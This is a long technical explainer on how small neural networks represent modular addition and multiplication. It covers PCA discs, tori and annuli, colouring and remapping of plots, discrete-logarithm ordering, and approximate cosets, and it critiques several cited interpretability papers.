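Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues ran PCA on one neuron cluster from each of their four network designs, all for n = 59. In the three networks that add the embeddings or pass them through attention, the first two components explained more than 99% of the variance. In the network that concatenates them, the first four components explained about 25% each. They downloaded the two attention networks, which Ziqian Zhong and colleagues had published in 2023.

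The 25% figure follows if the neurons have independent, evenly spread phases. Over all n² input pairs, cosθa, sinθa, cosθb and sinθb each have mean 0 and variance ½, and they are uncorrelated. The nonzero eigenvalues in PCA are therefore those of the 4 × 4 matrix ½WWᵀ, which depends only on the phases. For m such neurons, this matrix is m/4 times the identity, so all four eigenvalues equal m/4. Each neuron has variance 1, so the total variance is m and each eigenvalue is a quarter of it. For the disc, the two functions have variance 1 each, so both eigenvalues are m/2 and each is 50% of the total.

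Two symmetries explain these equalities. Replacing a with a + 1 rotates the pair (cosθa, sinθa) and leaves the full set of inputs unchanged, so if the neurons' phases also have no preferred direction, the cosine and sine must have equal variance. Swapping a and b exchanges the two circles, and a similar argument shows that they have equal variance.

Most clusters will fall somewhere between the two cases. Suppose a neuron's right phase is its left phase plus a random difference ε that is as often positive as negative, and let ρ be the average of cos ε. The four shares are then

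(1 + ρ)/4, (1 + ρ)/4, (1 − ρ)/4, (1 − ρ)/4.

PCA shows a disc when ρ = 1 and a torus when ρ = 0. If two components explain over 99% of the variance, ρ is above 0.98, so a neuron's two phases typically differ by less than about 11 degrees. The explained variances therefore measure phase alignment and are more informative than the label "disc" or "torus".

How equally the two principal components in a pair share the variance depends on how evenly the neurons' phases are spread. For a disc, their shares are (1 + κ)/2 and (1 − κ)/2, where κ is the length of the average of the vectors (cos 2φ, sin 2φ) over the neurons, and φ is a neuron's phase. For example, two neurons with phases 60 degrees apart give κ = ½, so the shares are 75% and 25% and the disc becomes an ellipse.

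In some trained networks, the phases are spread very evenly. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (not the paper with the single-irrep theorem), He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained 512 ReLU neurons on the complete table for addition modulo 23. Within a frequency, the averages of cos jφ and sin jφ were close to zero for j = 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the neurons had nearly the same amplitude. But McCracken and colleagues saw evenly spread phases in only about half of their cases and could not say why. So if PCA shows an ellipse instead of a round disc, the only reason may be that the cluster is small or its phases are uneven.

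When variances are equal, PCA's choice of axes is arbitrary. This only rotates a disc, but it can change how a torus looks. With four equal variances, PCA may return any four perpendicular axes in the four-dimensional space, so a plot of the first two components can show one of many projections. It may show a clean circle, with all values of b stacked on top of one another, or a disc, because adding the two circles is a projection of the torus. Even a slight alignment of the phases favours the disc, since it gives the two sum directions the largest variance. A round, filled plot of the first two components is therefore evidence against a torus only if those components also explain nearly all the variance.

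The pairing also explains some odd plots of embeddings. McCracken and colleagues applied PCA to the embeddings of a network for addition modulo 91, without separating the frequencies. The first and second components both had frequency 35, and plotting them against each other gave a circle. So did plotting the third against the fourth, which both had frequency 8. Plotting the first against the third gave a Lissajous curve, the looping figure that two waves of different frequencies trace. A Fourier transform of each component's coordinates shows which components share a frequency.

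### From the disc to an annulus

To follow the disc through the ReLU, it helps to write its points in polar form:

(cosθa + cosθb, sinθa + sinθb) = 2cos((θa − θb)/2) · (cos((θa + θb)/2), sin((θa + θb)/2)).

The distance from the centre is 2|cos((θa − θb)/2)|, so it depends only on a − b. The direction is (θa + θb)/2, or the opposite when cos((θa − θb)/2) is negative.

Because of this half turn, a point's direction alone does not give the sum. For n = 59 and f = 1, the pairs (1,1) and (30,31) both have the answer 2, but the first lies on the rim of the disc at 6.1 degrees and the second almost on the opposite rim, at 186.1 degrees. All 59 pairs with the answer 2 lie on the line through these two points. Doubling the angle would bring the two ends together, since 12.2 and 372.2 degrees are the same direction.

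The ReLU supplies the doubling. Let R be the radius of an input's point and ψ its direction plus the neuron's phase φ. The neuron's preactivation is R·cosψ, so its activation is R times the series for ReLU(cos x) given earlier:

R·[1/π + ½ cosψ + (2/3π) cos 2ψ − …].

The angle 2ψ in the third term is θa + θb + 2φ. Doubling ψ turns the half turn into a full turn, which drops out. The neuron's activation therefore contains a wave in a + b, mixed with terms that don't help.

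The outgoing weights pick out the useful term. In the transformer that Yip and colleagues studied, a neuron with input phase φ had outgoing weights for answer k proportional to cos(θk + 2φ), so the output phase was twice the input phase. He and colleagues found the same doubling in their network modulo 23. If one multiplies the activation by this weight and averages over evenly spread phases, every term cancels except the one in 2ψ. The cluster's contribution to answer k, per neuron, is

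(2/3π) · |cos((θa − θb)/2)| · cos(θa + θb − θk).

The largest terms that have to cancel contain φ, 2φ, 3φ and 4φ, the same multiples that He and colleagues found to average to about zero. Four evenly spaced neurons aren't enough, because the 4φ term survives and is as large as the term the network needs. Five neurons reduce the unwanted terms to roughly a tenth of the needed one.

Yip and colleagues describe this sum as numerical integration. Each neuron contributes the area of one rectangle under a curve, and the total area approximates an integral over all phases, which equals (2/3)cos(θa + θb − θk). Their network used frequencies 12, 18, 21 and 22, and the neurons' sum differed from the integral by 3% to 5%.

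For a fixed input pair, the formula is a wave in k that peaks at k = a + b. PCA of the output contributions therefore places the pair at angle θa + θb and at a distance from the centre proportional to |cos((θa − θb)/2)|. Each answer has its own ray, and the points on a ray differ only in a − b. Together the points form an annulus, a disc with a hole. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues observed this shape at the logits of all three networks whose preactivations form a disc. In the same networks, the summed activations of a cluster were strongest where a = b and faded with distance from that diagonal. This matches the constant term R/π in the expansion, because R is largest when a = b.

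### From the torus to a circle

With independent phases, the preactivation factorises in a similar way:

2 · cos((θa + θb + φL + φR)/2) · cos((θa − θb + φL − φR)/2).

In a disc cluster, φL − φR is zero and the second factor is the same for every neuron. Here each neuron has its own. It still responds weakly to some values of a − b, but these values differ from neuron to neuron. Averaged over all phase differences, the size of the second factor is 2/π, whatever a and b are. The contribution to answer k, per neuron, becomes

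(4/3π²) · cos(θa + θb − θk),

provided that the outgoing weights are cos(θk + φL + φR). Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, derive this value for ReLU networks with independent, uniformly distributed phases. The dependence on a − b has gone, so all pairs with the same answer land on the same point, and these points form a circle. In the concatenating network, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found a nearly uniform circle.

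Wang and colleagues also prove that the probability that such a network answers correctly tends to 1 as the number of neurons grows. Their bound is very loose. For n = 59, it is informative only above roughly 590 million neurons, while real networks work with a few hundred. The average explains the shape well, but the proof gives little information about how many neurons a cluster needs.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues suggest that all four designs approximate one map from the torus to the circle:

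(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄) → (x₁x₃ − x₂x₄, x₁x₄ + x₂x₃).

The map sends the angles θa and θb to the point at angle θa + θb. On this view, a concatenating network approximates the map directly, while the other networks first flatten the torus into a disc.

### The inputs a disc handles badly

For n = 59 and f = 1, the disc consists of 30 rings with 59 points each, one ring for every distance between a and b. Distance is the number of steps between a and b the shorter way round the circle of 59 numbers, so it runs from 0 to 29. The table gives the radius of some rings and the contribution per neuron to the correct answer.

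| Distance between a and b | Radius on the disc | Contribution, equal phases | Contribution, independent phases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.000 | 0.212 | 0.135 |
| 10 | 1.723 | 0.183 | 0.135 |
| 20 | 0.969 | 0.103 | 0.135 |
| 29 | 0.053 | 0.006 | 0.135 |

The smallest radius is 2·sin(π/118), or about 0.053. On that ring, the two inputs are almost opposite each other on the circle and nearly cancel when the network adds them. The cluster's support for the correct answer is then less than 3% of its support when a = b. Averaged over all distances, the disc and torus clusters contribute the same amount, but the disc cluster contributes more up to distance 16 and less beyond it.

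The hole in the annulus is equally small, less than 3% of the outer radius. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues used persistent homology, which counts the holes in a cloud of points, and it sometimes classified the logits as a disc. The hole's small size probably explains this, because in every such case that they checked by hand, the method had missed a small hole.

Inputs that are weak at one frequency are stronger at others. At frequency 2, a pair at distance 29 has radius 2·cos(π/59), or 1.997, almost the maximum. Frequency 2 is weakest at distance 15, where frequency 1 still gives a radius of 1.39. The four frequencies in the network of Yip and colleagues complement one another in the same way. If their clusters are equally strong, the sum of the four factors |cos((θa − θb)/2)| is 4 when a = b and has a minimum of 1.41, at distance 12.

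A single frequency would be a poor solution even without the weak ring. At f = 1, the answers next to the correct one score 99.4% as high, because cos(2π/59) = 0.994. The near-ties are 5 away from the correct answer at frequency 12, and 23 away at frequency 18. Only the correct answer is at the peak of every wave. McCracken and colleagues use this fact to estimate how many frequencies a network needs, but they assume that every cluster produces a full-strength cosine for every input. This is true of circles but not discs, so their estimate is somewhat too low for networks with discs.

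Trained networks also have a remedy inside each cluster. Yip and colleagues fitted the logits of their transformer with the annulus formula, including the factor |cos((θa − θb)/2)|, and obtained an R² of 0.86. Without that factor, the fit rose to 0.98. This is surprising for a network whose preactivations should form discs. They traced the discrepancy to a weak second wave in each neuron at twice its main frequency, with phase 2φ + π. One can write ReLU(x) as x/2 + |x|/2. The |x|/2 part alone followed the annulus formula closely, with an R² of 0.99. The x/2 part passes the second wave on to the logits, where it adds a term proportional to

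−cos(θa − θb) · cos(θa + θb − θk).

When a and b are nearly opposite, cos(θa − θb) is close to −1, so this term supports the correct answer where the main wave fails.

Even a very weak second wave can matter. If it holds 4% of a neuron's variance, the contribution to the correct answer stays between about 0.10 and 0.15 per neuron at every distance, instead of ranging from 0.006 to 0.212. PCA of the preactivations would still show a disc, with 96% of the variance in two components, but the output contributions would lie much closer to a circle.

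## Choosing what to colour the points by

PCA places the points using the activations alone. The analyst then picks a function of the input pair, called the colouring variable, and colours each point by its value. The same cloud can look orderly under one colouring variable and random under another.

### One disc, several colourings

In the preactivation disc for addition modulo 59 at frequency 1, (a,b) and (b,a) share a spot. Colouring by the distance between a and b gives rings, because a point's distance from the centre depends only on how far apart a and b are. The signed difference a − b is a poor choice because (10,20) and (20,10) share a spot but have differences of −10 and 10.

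Colouring the points by the sum a + b modulo 59 gives spokes, because all 59 pairs with a given sum lie on one diameter, 29 on one side of the centre and 30 on the other. The colours should come from a colour wheel, where the last hue runs into the first, because 58 and 0 are neighbours. Pairs with a = b lie on the rim and have sum 2a, so one trip round the rim passes through the whole wheel twice.

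Colouring by a alone doesn't work on a disc. The pairs with a given a lie on a circle of radius 1 that passes almost through the centre, and every spot off the rim lies on two such circles, one for each of its inputs, so (a,b) and (b,a) land on the same spot. The plotting program shows whichever point it drew last. If the rows are in order of a, the pair with the larger a is drawn last, so the plot shows max(a,b), with a seam that has nothing to do with the network. On a torus every pair has its own point, so colouring by a works.

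Another option is to colour the points by activation strength, the sum of a neuron cluster's activations for each input. On a disc with evenly spread phases, the strength per neuron falls from 0.64 on the rim to 0.02 on the innermost ring, so the plot shows the same rings as before. In the concatenating network of Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, no point lay near the origin, and the cluster responded about equally to every input. This matches the torus formula, which places every point √2 from the origin and gives an average activation of 4/π², or about 0.41, for every pair.

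A viewer might conclude from the rings alone that the cluster measures the distance between its inputs, or from the spokes alone that it adds them. Both plots are accurate, so choosing between these readings requires examining what the next layer can do with the points.

### Where the sum becomes readable

The pairs (10,20) and (40,49) both have the answer 30, since 40 + 49 − 59 = 30. The pair (10,21) has the answer 31. The table gives their positions in two plots of the same neuron cluster, one of preactivations and one of output contributions. In the plot of output contributions, a disc cluster produces an annulus with one ray per answer.

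| Pair | Answer | Preactivations: angle and radius | Output contributions: angle and size per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10,20) | 30 | 91.5°, 1.72 | 183.1°, 0.183 |
| (40,49) | 30 | 271.5°, 1.77 | 183.1°, 0.188 |
| (10,21) | 31 | 94.6°, 1.67 | 189.2°, 0.177 |

On the disc, (10,20) and (40,49), which have the same answer, are 3.50 apart on opposite sides of the centre, while (10,21) is 0.11 from (10,20). In the output contributions, (10,20) and (40,49) lie on the same ray, almost at the same point, and (10,21) is nearly four times as far from (10,20) as (40,49) is.

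The ReLU must be the step that makes the sum readable, since only it and the outgoing weights come between these two plots, and the outgoing weights are linear. On the disc, for every answer, the 59 pairs with that answer average out to the exact centre. A linear map sends equal averages to equal averages, so no weights applied directly to the preactivations could score an answer higher, on average, when it is right than when it is wrong. In the output contributions, the averages for the 59 answers are spread evenly round a circle.

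The spokes on the disc are weak evidence that the network has added the two inputs. A point's position on the disc determines the inputs apart from their order, so it determines their sum, their distance and anything else computable from an unordered pair. Scrambling the outgoing weights would make the network's answers wrong but leave the coloured disc unchanged.

A better check is to change the inputs and see whether the output shifts by the same amount as the sum. McCracken and colleagues added 2 to each input of a network trained on addition modulo 91, and each cluster's contribution to the logits shifted by about 4.

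The choice of rows also limits which colourings one can compare. For the embedding plots of that network, McCracken and colleagues used only the 91 pairs (0,0), (1,1), …, (90,90), which cover every answer exactly once. But on these pairs a, b and a + b determine one another, so no colouring can show whether a position depends on one input or on the sum.

### Remapping: a hue that follows the circle

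Consecutive numbers are neighbours on the circle only at frequency 1, so colouring by a + b can make an orderly shape look scrambled at other frequencies. For example, the adding network of Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues had a cluster of frequency 27, which puts element x at the angle 2π·27x/59.

The next position on this circle after x is a turn of 2π/59 away and holds the element x + u, where 27u ≡ 1 (mod 59). This gives u = 35, because 27·35 = 945 = 16·59 + 1. Starting from 0, the elements appear in the order 0, 35, 11, 46, 22, 57, 33 and so on.

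Remapping replaces each element x with its position y = 27x mod 59. The wave cos(2π·27x/59) then becomes cos(2πy/59), which has frequency 1. For a plot of output contributions, the matching hue is 27(a + b) mod 59. The table compares this hue with two others.

| Value that sets the hue, modulo 59 | Change from one answer to the next round the circle | Turn on the colour wheel |
|---|---|---|
| a + b | 35, or 24 steps backwards | 146° |
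| 35(a + b) | 45, or 14 steps backwards | 85° |
| 27(a + b) | 1 | 6° |

Only multiplying by the frequency gives smooth colours. It also gives smooth colours on the preactivation disc, where the hue again goes round the colour wheel twice.

The papers that introduced remapping state it in terms of the inverse, which makes it easy to apply backwards. McCracken and colleagues define a step size d as the inverse of the frequency, so d = 35 for frequency 27 mod 59, and define the remapped wave g by g(d·x) = h(x), where h is the original wave. Taken literally, this sends x to 35x and gives g(y) = cos(2π·27²y/59). Since 27² leaves remainder 21 when divided by 59, g has frequency 21 instead of 1. Their proof about approximate cosets uses d correctly, as the difference between neighbours on the circle. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues remap in the same direction as the printed definition, sending (a,b)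 to (da,db) and giving the colour as (d·a + d·b) mod 59.

The confusion may arise because the inverse is the correct multiplier for building a reordered array, where entry y of the new array comes from entry 35y of the old one. To label or colour a given element, one multiplies by 27. For n = 59, the two multipliers agree only at frequency 1, so testing the code on a cluster of frequency 1 would not reveal the mistake.

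If the frequency shares a factor with n, it has no inverse mod n, so one first divides both by the common factor. For frequency 35 and n = 91, this leaves 5 and 13, so x maps to 5x mod 13. The seven members of each coset then share one position and one hue.

Each frequency needs its own multiplier, so no single ordering of the 59 numbers makes the colours vary smoothly in every cluster. The four clusters that Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues plotted side by side had frequencies 27, 17, 21 and 22, so each needed its own colouring.

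### Multiplication and the discrete logarithm

Remapping only multiplies the labels by a constant. A different kind of relabelling is useful for multiplication modulo a prime, and researchers misdescribed what networks had learned because they left it out.

The numbers 1 to 112 form a cyclic group under multiplication modulo 113. The powers of 3 run through all of them, starting 1, 3, 9, 27, 81, 17, 51, 40. The discrete logarithm of a number is the exponent of 3 that produces it, so log 9 = 2, log 17 = 5 and log 40 = 7. Multiplying numbers adds their logarithms modulo 112. For example, 9·17 = 153, which leaves remainder 40 when divided by 113, and the logarithm of 40 is 2 + 5 = 7. Replacing every number with its logarithm therefore turns the multiplication table into the addition table modulo 112.

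Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, trained one-layer transformers on multiplication modulo 97 and took the Fourier transform of the embedding in ordinary integer order. Every frequency had more than half the strength of the strongest, counting cosines and sines separately. They found no favoured frequencies and concluded that multiplication uses all of them. For addition, also in integer order, *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* found that five frequencies held 98.5% of the energy in a transformer's embedding and about 75% in those of the networks without attention.

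Nguyen (2026) showed in *The Discrete-Log Clock* that this result came from the order of the rows. Nguyen trained the transformer design of Nanda and colleagues to multiply nonzero numbers modulo 113, using 3,763 of the 12,544 pairs. The network had memorised these pairs by about epoch 500 and generalised between epochs 9,000 and 14,000. Nguyen then analysed the same trained weights twice, once with the rows in integer order and once with them in logarithm order.

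| Measure | Integer order | Logarithm order |
|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient of the embedding's frequency strengths | 0.071 | 0.579 |
| Effective number of frequencies | 52.7 | 4.1 |
| Frequencies more than five times the median strength | 0 | 4 |
| Neurons with over 85% of their energy at one frequency | 0 of 512 | 496 of 512 |
| Average share of a neuron's energy at its strongest frequency | 5.4% | 92.5% |

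The Gini coefficient is 0 when all frequencies are equally strong and close to 1 when only one is present. A value of 0.579 can fit a spectrum with four dominant peaks, even though it is well below 1. If the four peaks were equally tall and the other 52 frequencies equally low, this value would mean the peaks were about 24 times as tall as the rest. The rest would then hold about 2% of the energy, and the effective number of frequencies would be 4.2, close to the 4.1 that Nguyen measured.

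The principal components of the embedding changed in the same way. They all looked like noise in integer order, but several looked like sinusoids in logarithm order. Once Nguyen had reordered both axes of the neurons' activation heatmaps, which have one input along each axis, the heatmaps showed diagonal stripes, indicating a wave in log a + log b.

A short calculation shows why integer order hides this structure so completely. Take a single wave in logarithm order, χ(a) = exp(2πik·log a/112). Its strength at integer frequency m is the absolute value of

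Σₐ χ(a)·exp(−2πima/113).

Replacing a with a/m modulo 113 only reorders the terms, but it removes m from the exponential and leaves a factor of χ(1/m), which has absolute value 1, in front of the sum. The strength is therefore the same for every m from 1 to 112, and a single frequency in logarithm order becomes an exactly flat spectrum in integer order. Nguyen's integer-order transform used a period of 112 instead of 113, so its spectrum is only approximately flat.

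The same algebra probably also explains why Furuta and colleagues found mostly cosine components for multiplication. Modulo 97, the logarithm of −1 is 48, half of 96. A wave of even frequency in the logarithm therefore has the same value at a and −a, so in integer order it contains only cosines. The cosine bias would follow if the networks relied mainly on even frequencies. Their results for aⁿ + bⁿ fit this explanation, because the bias was stronger when n was even, and aⁿ is then the same for a and −a.

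Furuta and colleagues also found a hint that multiplication and addition share a mechanism. They froze the inner layers of a transformer trained on one operation and trained only new input and output tables for the other. The model generalised faster in both directions, but reusing one operation's embedding for the other hindered generalisation. This is what one would expect if the embedding supplies the logarithm and the inner layers add.

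Others had used logarithm order before Nguyen. In *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024), Doshi, He and colleagues reordered the weights of a trained 500-neuron network by the logarithm modulo 97 and found periodic neurons. Nguyen's paper incorrectly says that they analysed multiplication in integer order. In *Emergence in non-neural models* (2024), Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues used logarithm order modulo 61, both for neural networks and for a kernel method that doesn't use gradient descent. For multiplication, the matrices describing which input features these models relied on had no obvious structure until the researchers sorted the rows and columns by the logarithm, which revealed stripes.

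Mallinar and colleagues then transformed the inputs with random matrices that had the same striped structure, in logarithm order for multiplication, and trained new networks on 17.5% of the pairs. These networks reached 100% test accuracy within several hundred epochs, while networks with ordinary inputs had not reached it after 3,000. Nguyen adds a ReLU transformer and a direct comparison of the two orders on the same weights.

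Nguyen's four key frequencies are 2, 8, 47 and 56. At frequency 56, half of 112, the wave alternates between +1 and −1, so its value depends only on whether the logarithm is even or odd. This separates the numbers that are squares modulo 113 from those that are not. Frequencies 2, 8 and 56 are even, so each has the same value for an answer c and its negative −c, whose logarithms differ by 56. Only frequency 47 distinguishes the two. Nguyen calls the four frequencies incommensurate, which overlooks the factor of 2 that three of them share. The frequency labels also depend on the choice of 3 as the base of the logarithm. Changing to another of the 48 possible bases permutes the frequencies but preserves their common factors with 112 and the sparsity of the spectrum.

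In follow-up experiments on ten primes from 59 to 113, Nguyen found sparse spectra with four to seven key frequencies for each prime. Across random seeds for 113, the Gini coefficient ranged from 0.45 to 0.61, and the mechanism appeared in about 80% of runs. Nguyen calls the mechanism universal, but the other fifth of the runs remain unexplained. The results strongly support the claim that the embedding represents logarithms. Nguyen also claims that the network then adds these logarithms by the algorithm Nanda and colleagues described, but this doesn't follow from the ordering, and researchers dispute that algorithm even for ordinary addition.

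### A list of colours to fix in advance

Most analyses can start by colouring the same points, on the same axes, by each of a few variables in turn. Each colouring is most useful for ruling out possible explanations.

| Colouring variable | What it can rule out |
|---|---|
| Each input, a and then b | If pairs with different a share a spot, the points don't keep the order of the inputs, so they don't form a full torus. If a alone fixes the position, the neurons aren't combining the inputs. |
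| Product, ab or a + b | If the points for every answer have the same average, a linear layer can't yet read the answer from them. |
| Difference, a − b, or a⁻¹b and ab⁻¹ in a non-commutative group | If pairs with the same product but different differences lie apart, position doesn't depend on the product alone. |
| Coset of a, of b and of the product, on each side | If a point cluster mixes several cosets of a subgroup, those cosets don't account for the cluster. In a non-commutative group, it may still be pure for the cosets on the other side. |
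| Sign or parity | If even and odd elements are mixed in every point cluster, parity isn't what separates the clusters. |
| Activation strength | If the strength is uniform, the shape doesn't come from some inputs driving the neurons harder than others. |

Some of these variables make sense only for certain groups. Parity makes sense for S₅, because the parities of two permutations determine the parity of their product. This fails for addition modulo 59, where sums wrap round and an even number plus an odd one can be even (58 + 1 = 0). For multiplication modulo 113, the relevant parity is the parity of the discrete logarithm.

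The analyst should write down the list of colourings before looking at the plots, because with enough freedom some colouring will make almost any plot look orderly. Suppose the 59 answers occupy 59 separate places round a circle in random order. An analyst who may relabel the answers at will can number them in the order they appear, which makes the hue perfectly smooth. Ignoring rotations and reflections, there are 58!/2 such orders, or about 10⁷⁸. Remapping allows only 29 of them, one for each frequency. If the analyst also takes the frequency from the Fourier transform of the neurons, only one order is left to test, and a smooth hue is then real evidence about the network.

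Logarithm order passes the same test, since it follows from the task and the choice of base doesn't affect the sparsity. A colour found by trying many possibilities can still be a hypothesis worth testing on a network trained from a different seed.

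## Point clusters and continuous shapes: exact and approximate cosets

In addition modulo 59, each element has its own position on the circle at every frequency, so PCA plots look continuous. When the modulus n is composite, several elements share a position at some frequencies, and the disc or torus breaks up into separate point clusters. Whether this happens depends on the greatest common divisor of the frequency and n.

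### How many positions a frequency distinguishes

Let g be the greatest common divisor of f and n. The wave cos(2πfx/n) repeats every n/g steps, so it has the same value at all elements with the same remainder modulo n/g. These elements form a coset of the subgroup of order g. In a neuron cluster of frequency f, each input therefore has only n/g possible positions, and the input pairs fall on (n/g)² points of the torus, with g² pairs at each.

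McCracken and colleagues illustrate this with frequency 11 for n = 66 and n = 67. For n = 66, g is 11 and each input has six positions, 60 degrees apart. The elements 0, 6, 12, …, 60 share one position, 1, 7, 13, …, 61 share the next, and so on. The 4,356 input pairs map to 36 points of the torus, 121 to each. With equal phases, the disc has only 19 points: the centre and six at each of the radii 1, √3 and 2.

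| Frequency, n = 66 | Elements per position | Positions per input | Points on the torus | Points on the disc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 66 | 4,356 | 2,179 |
| 2 | 2 | 33 | 1,089 | 561 |
| 3 | 3 | 22 | 484 | 243 |
| 6 | 6 | 11 | 121 | 66 |
| 11 | 11 | 6 | 36 | 19 |
| 22 | 22 | 3 | 9 | 6 |
| 33 | 33 | 2 | 4 | 3 |

Exact cosets don't always look like separate point clusters. At frequency 2, elements coincide in pairs, but the 33 positions are only 11 degrees apart, so the plot looks almost as full as at frequency 1. Points can also be widely spaced when no inputs coincide, as on a torus for addition modulo 7, which has 49 points with one input pair on each. Counting the inputs at each point is therefore a better test for exact cosets than looking for gaps.

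The centre of the 19-point disc holds the pairs whose inputs differ by 3 modulo 6, a sixth of all pairs. For these pairs, the contributions of the two inputs cancel, so all simple neurons in that frequency's cluster have preactivation zero and other frequencies have to supply the answer. The answers come from three different cosets, so colouring by the coset of the answer misleadingly makes this point cluster look like evidence against cosets.

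For n = 67, no two elements coincide. The inverse of 11 modulo 67 is 61, or −6, so neighbours on the circle differ by 6. The order round the circle is 0, 6, 12, …, 66, then 5, 11, …, 65, then 4, 10, …, 64, and so on. The torus has 4,489 separate points and the disc 2,278. Colouring the circle by remainder modulo 6 would give six solid arcs, although 67 is prime and the group therefore has no useful subgroup. Only the even spacing of the points shows that these arcs aren't cosets.

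Both patterns can occur in one network. In the embeddings that McCracken and colleagues plotted for a network modulo 91, the circle for frequency 35 consisted of 13 point clusters, while the circle for frequency 8 had a separate position for every element.

### Cayley graphs and approximate cosets

A Cayley graph of a group has one vertex for each element and an edge from each element x to x + s for every step s in a chosen set. In C₆, a step of 1 gives a single cycle through all six elements. A step of 2 gives two triangles, {0,2,4} and {1,3,5}, and a step of 3 gives three separate pairs.

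McCracken and colleagues describe a neuron using the step size d from remapping, where a step of d leads to the next position on the neuron's circle. They merge the members of each exact coset into one vertex, leaving a single cycle of n/g vertices. The distance between two elements is the number of edges on the shortest path between their vertices, so members of the same coset are at distance 0.

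An approximate coset is a run of neighbours on this cycle:

{c − k₁d, …, c − d, c, c + d, …, c + k₂d}.

For n = 67 and f = 11, the run of five centred on 0 is {55, 61, 0, 6, 12}. The caption to the paper's example gives the step as ±11, which is the frequency instead of its inverse, ±6. Element 11 is 13 positions away from 0 on this neuron's circle.

The moduli 66 and 67 give similar neurons. A wave of frequency 11 that peaks at 0 is positive on 33 elements in both cases. For n = 66, it equals 1 on 11 of these elements and ½ on the other 22. For n = 67, its positive values range in small steps from 1 at 0, through 0.996 at ±6, down to 0.07.

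### What the theorem says about a neuron

McCracken and colleagues prove that simple neurons in the first layer activate on an approximate coset containing the correct answer. Suppose a neuron responds most strongly to the inputs s_A and s_B. If a is m steps from s_A and b is m′ steps from s_B, its preactivation is

cos(2πm/n′) + cos(2πm′/n′), where n′ = n/g.

The answer a + b is then m + m′ steps from s_A + s_B, the answer to which the neuron has its largest outgoing weight. If a is within a few steps of s_A and b is within a few steps of s_B, the neuron responds strongly and the correct answer is close to s_A + s_B.

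The strength of the response is essential. Counting steps the shorter way round, the preactivation is positive exactly when |m| + |m′| < n′/2. For n = 67 and f = 11, this is true of 2,245 of the 4,489 pairs, including 33 or 34 of the 67 pairs for each possible answer, so knowing only whether the neuron is active gives almost no information about the answer. The average activation is much more informative. It is 0.64 over the pairs whose answer is s_A + s_B and 0.015 over those whose answer is farthest from it.

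The theorem also states that neurons in later layers activate on linear combinations of approximate cosets. This doesn't restrict their activations, because every function on the group is such a combination. Subtracting a run from the same run extended by one element leaves only that element, and any function is a linear combination of single elements.

### The approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem

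By the Chinese Remainder Theorem, if n is a product of numbers, no two of which share a factor greater than 1, the remainders modulo those numbers determine a number modulo n. For example, 91 = 7·13. The numbers with remainder 3 modulo 7 are 3, 10, 17 and so on, and those with remainder 10 modulo 13 are 10, 23, 36 and so on. The only number below 91 in both lists is 10. One can therefore add modulo 91 by adding modulo 7 and modulo 13 separately and then finding the number below 91 that fits both results.

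McCracken and colleagues describe an exact construction with one neuron for each coset, whose bias keeps it inactive unless the answer is in that coset. They argue that trained networks use a looser version, the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. Each neuron cluster gives every candidate answer a score, which falls with the candidate's distance from the correct answer on that cluster's cycle. Each candidate's logit is the sum of its scores. A wrong answer that is close to the correct one on one cycle is usually further away on another.

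In an example with frequencies 6 and 11, losing exact cosets only slightly reduces the margin between the correct answer and the strongest wrong answers. Suppose each frequency contributes a full-strength cosine, so the correct answer scores 2. For n = 66, frequency 6 gives the remainder modulo 11 and frequency 11 gives the remainder modulo 6. The strongest wrong answers are 12 away from the correct one and score 1.84. Their remainder modulo 6 is correct, and their remainder modulo 11 differs by 1. For n = 67, neither frequency corresponds to a remainder, but the strongest wrong answers are again 12 away and score 1.87. The margin is 0.16 for n = 66 and 0.13 for n = 67.

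### Why about log n frequencies are enough

The section on building the matrix gave a bound on the number of frequencies a network needs. McCracken and colleagues derive it by estimating how many wrong answers stay competitive. With m frequencies, the correct answer scores m, and a wrong answer is competitive if it scores within δm of that. It must then be near the correct answer on nearly every cycle at once. For random frequencies, the expected number of competitive wrong answers is at most about

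(n/2) · (δe/π)^(m/2),

counting the answers x above and x below the correct one as a single case, since they always score the same. Each additional frequency multiplies this number by the same factor, so m has to grow only like the logarithm of n. The bound comes from requiring the number to be less than 1 − p, where p is the desired probability of success.

The formula is simplest for δ = π/e³, or about 0.156. Each additional frequency then divides the number of competitive wrong answers by e, and p = ½ gives m > ln n. For n = 91, ln n is about 4.5, and the network described above had four neuron clusters.

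The derivation is heuristic. It approximates each cosine by a parabola and assumes that all clusters are equally strong and that frequencies are independent. Frequencies aren't quite independent in trained networks. Across 100,000 runs modulo 91, networks that had learned frequency 2 were less likely to have learned 1 or 4. The bound also shows only how many frequencies are enough. A single frequency with no factor in common with n gives the correct answer the highest score, though by a tiny margin, and networks rarely learn such a solution.

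McCracken and colleagues trained networks without attention on 21 moduli from 3 to 4,999, and transformers on moduli up to 4,013. The moduli included primes, powers of 2 and numbers with many factors, such as 720. Logarithmic curves closely fitted the number of frequencies, with little sign that factors of n mattered, for every architecture except, again, the network with one hidden layer and one-hot inputs. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Group Representations*, a summary of work by He and colleagues, describes how that network's neurons reach the answer by a kind of majority vote.

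### Does "approximate coset" explain more than "sinusoid"?

The frequency counts can't settle this, because the bound uses only cosines. A preference for exact cosets would be better evidence that networks approximate the Chinese Remainder Theorem, but the results are mixed. Across 5,000 networks trained modulo 66, McCracken and colleagues found a preference for exact-coset frequencies in every architecture. But across 100,000 networks trained modulo 91, all frequencies were about equally common, as they were modulo the prime 89.

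The researchers first hypothesized that networks learn the exact theorem, but many networks had only one exact-coset frequency among several others. Chance would produce much the same result for n = 91. Nine of the 45 frequencies share a factor with 91, so a network with four or five random frequencies would have about one of these on average.

The number of positions may explain why the two moduli differ. Modulo 66, neuron clusters of frequency 22 or 33 were much smaller than the others. These frequencies have only three and two positions per input, respectively, so a few neurons can cover them. Modulo 91, every exact-coset frequency has at least seven positions. Networks may therefore favour frequencies with very few positions rather than exact cosets in general. This would also help explain why only some exact cosets need fewer neurons, a question McCracken and colleagues leave open.

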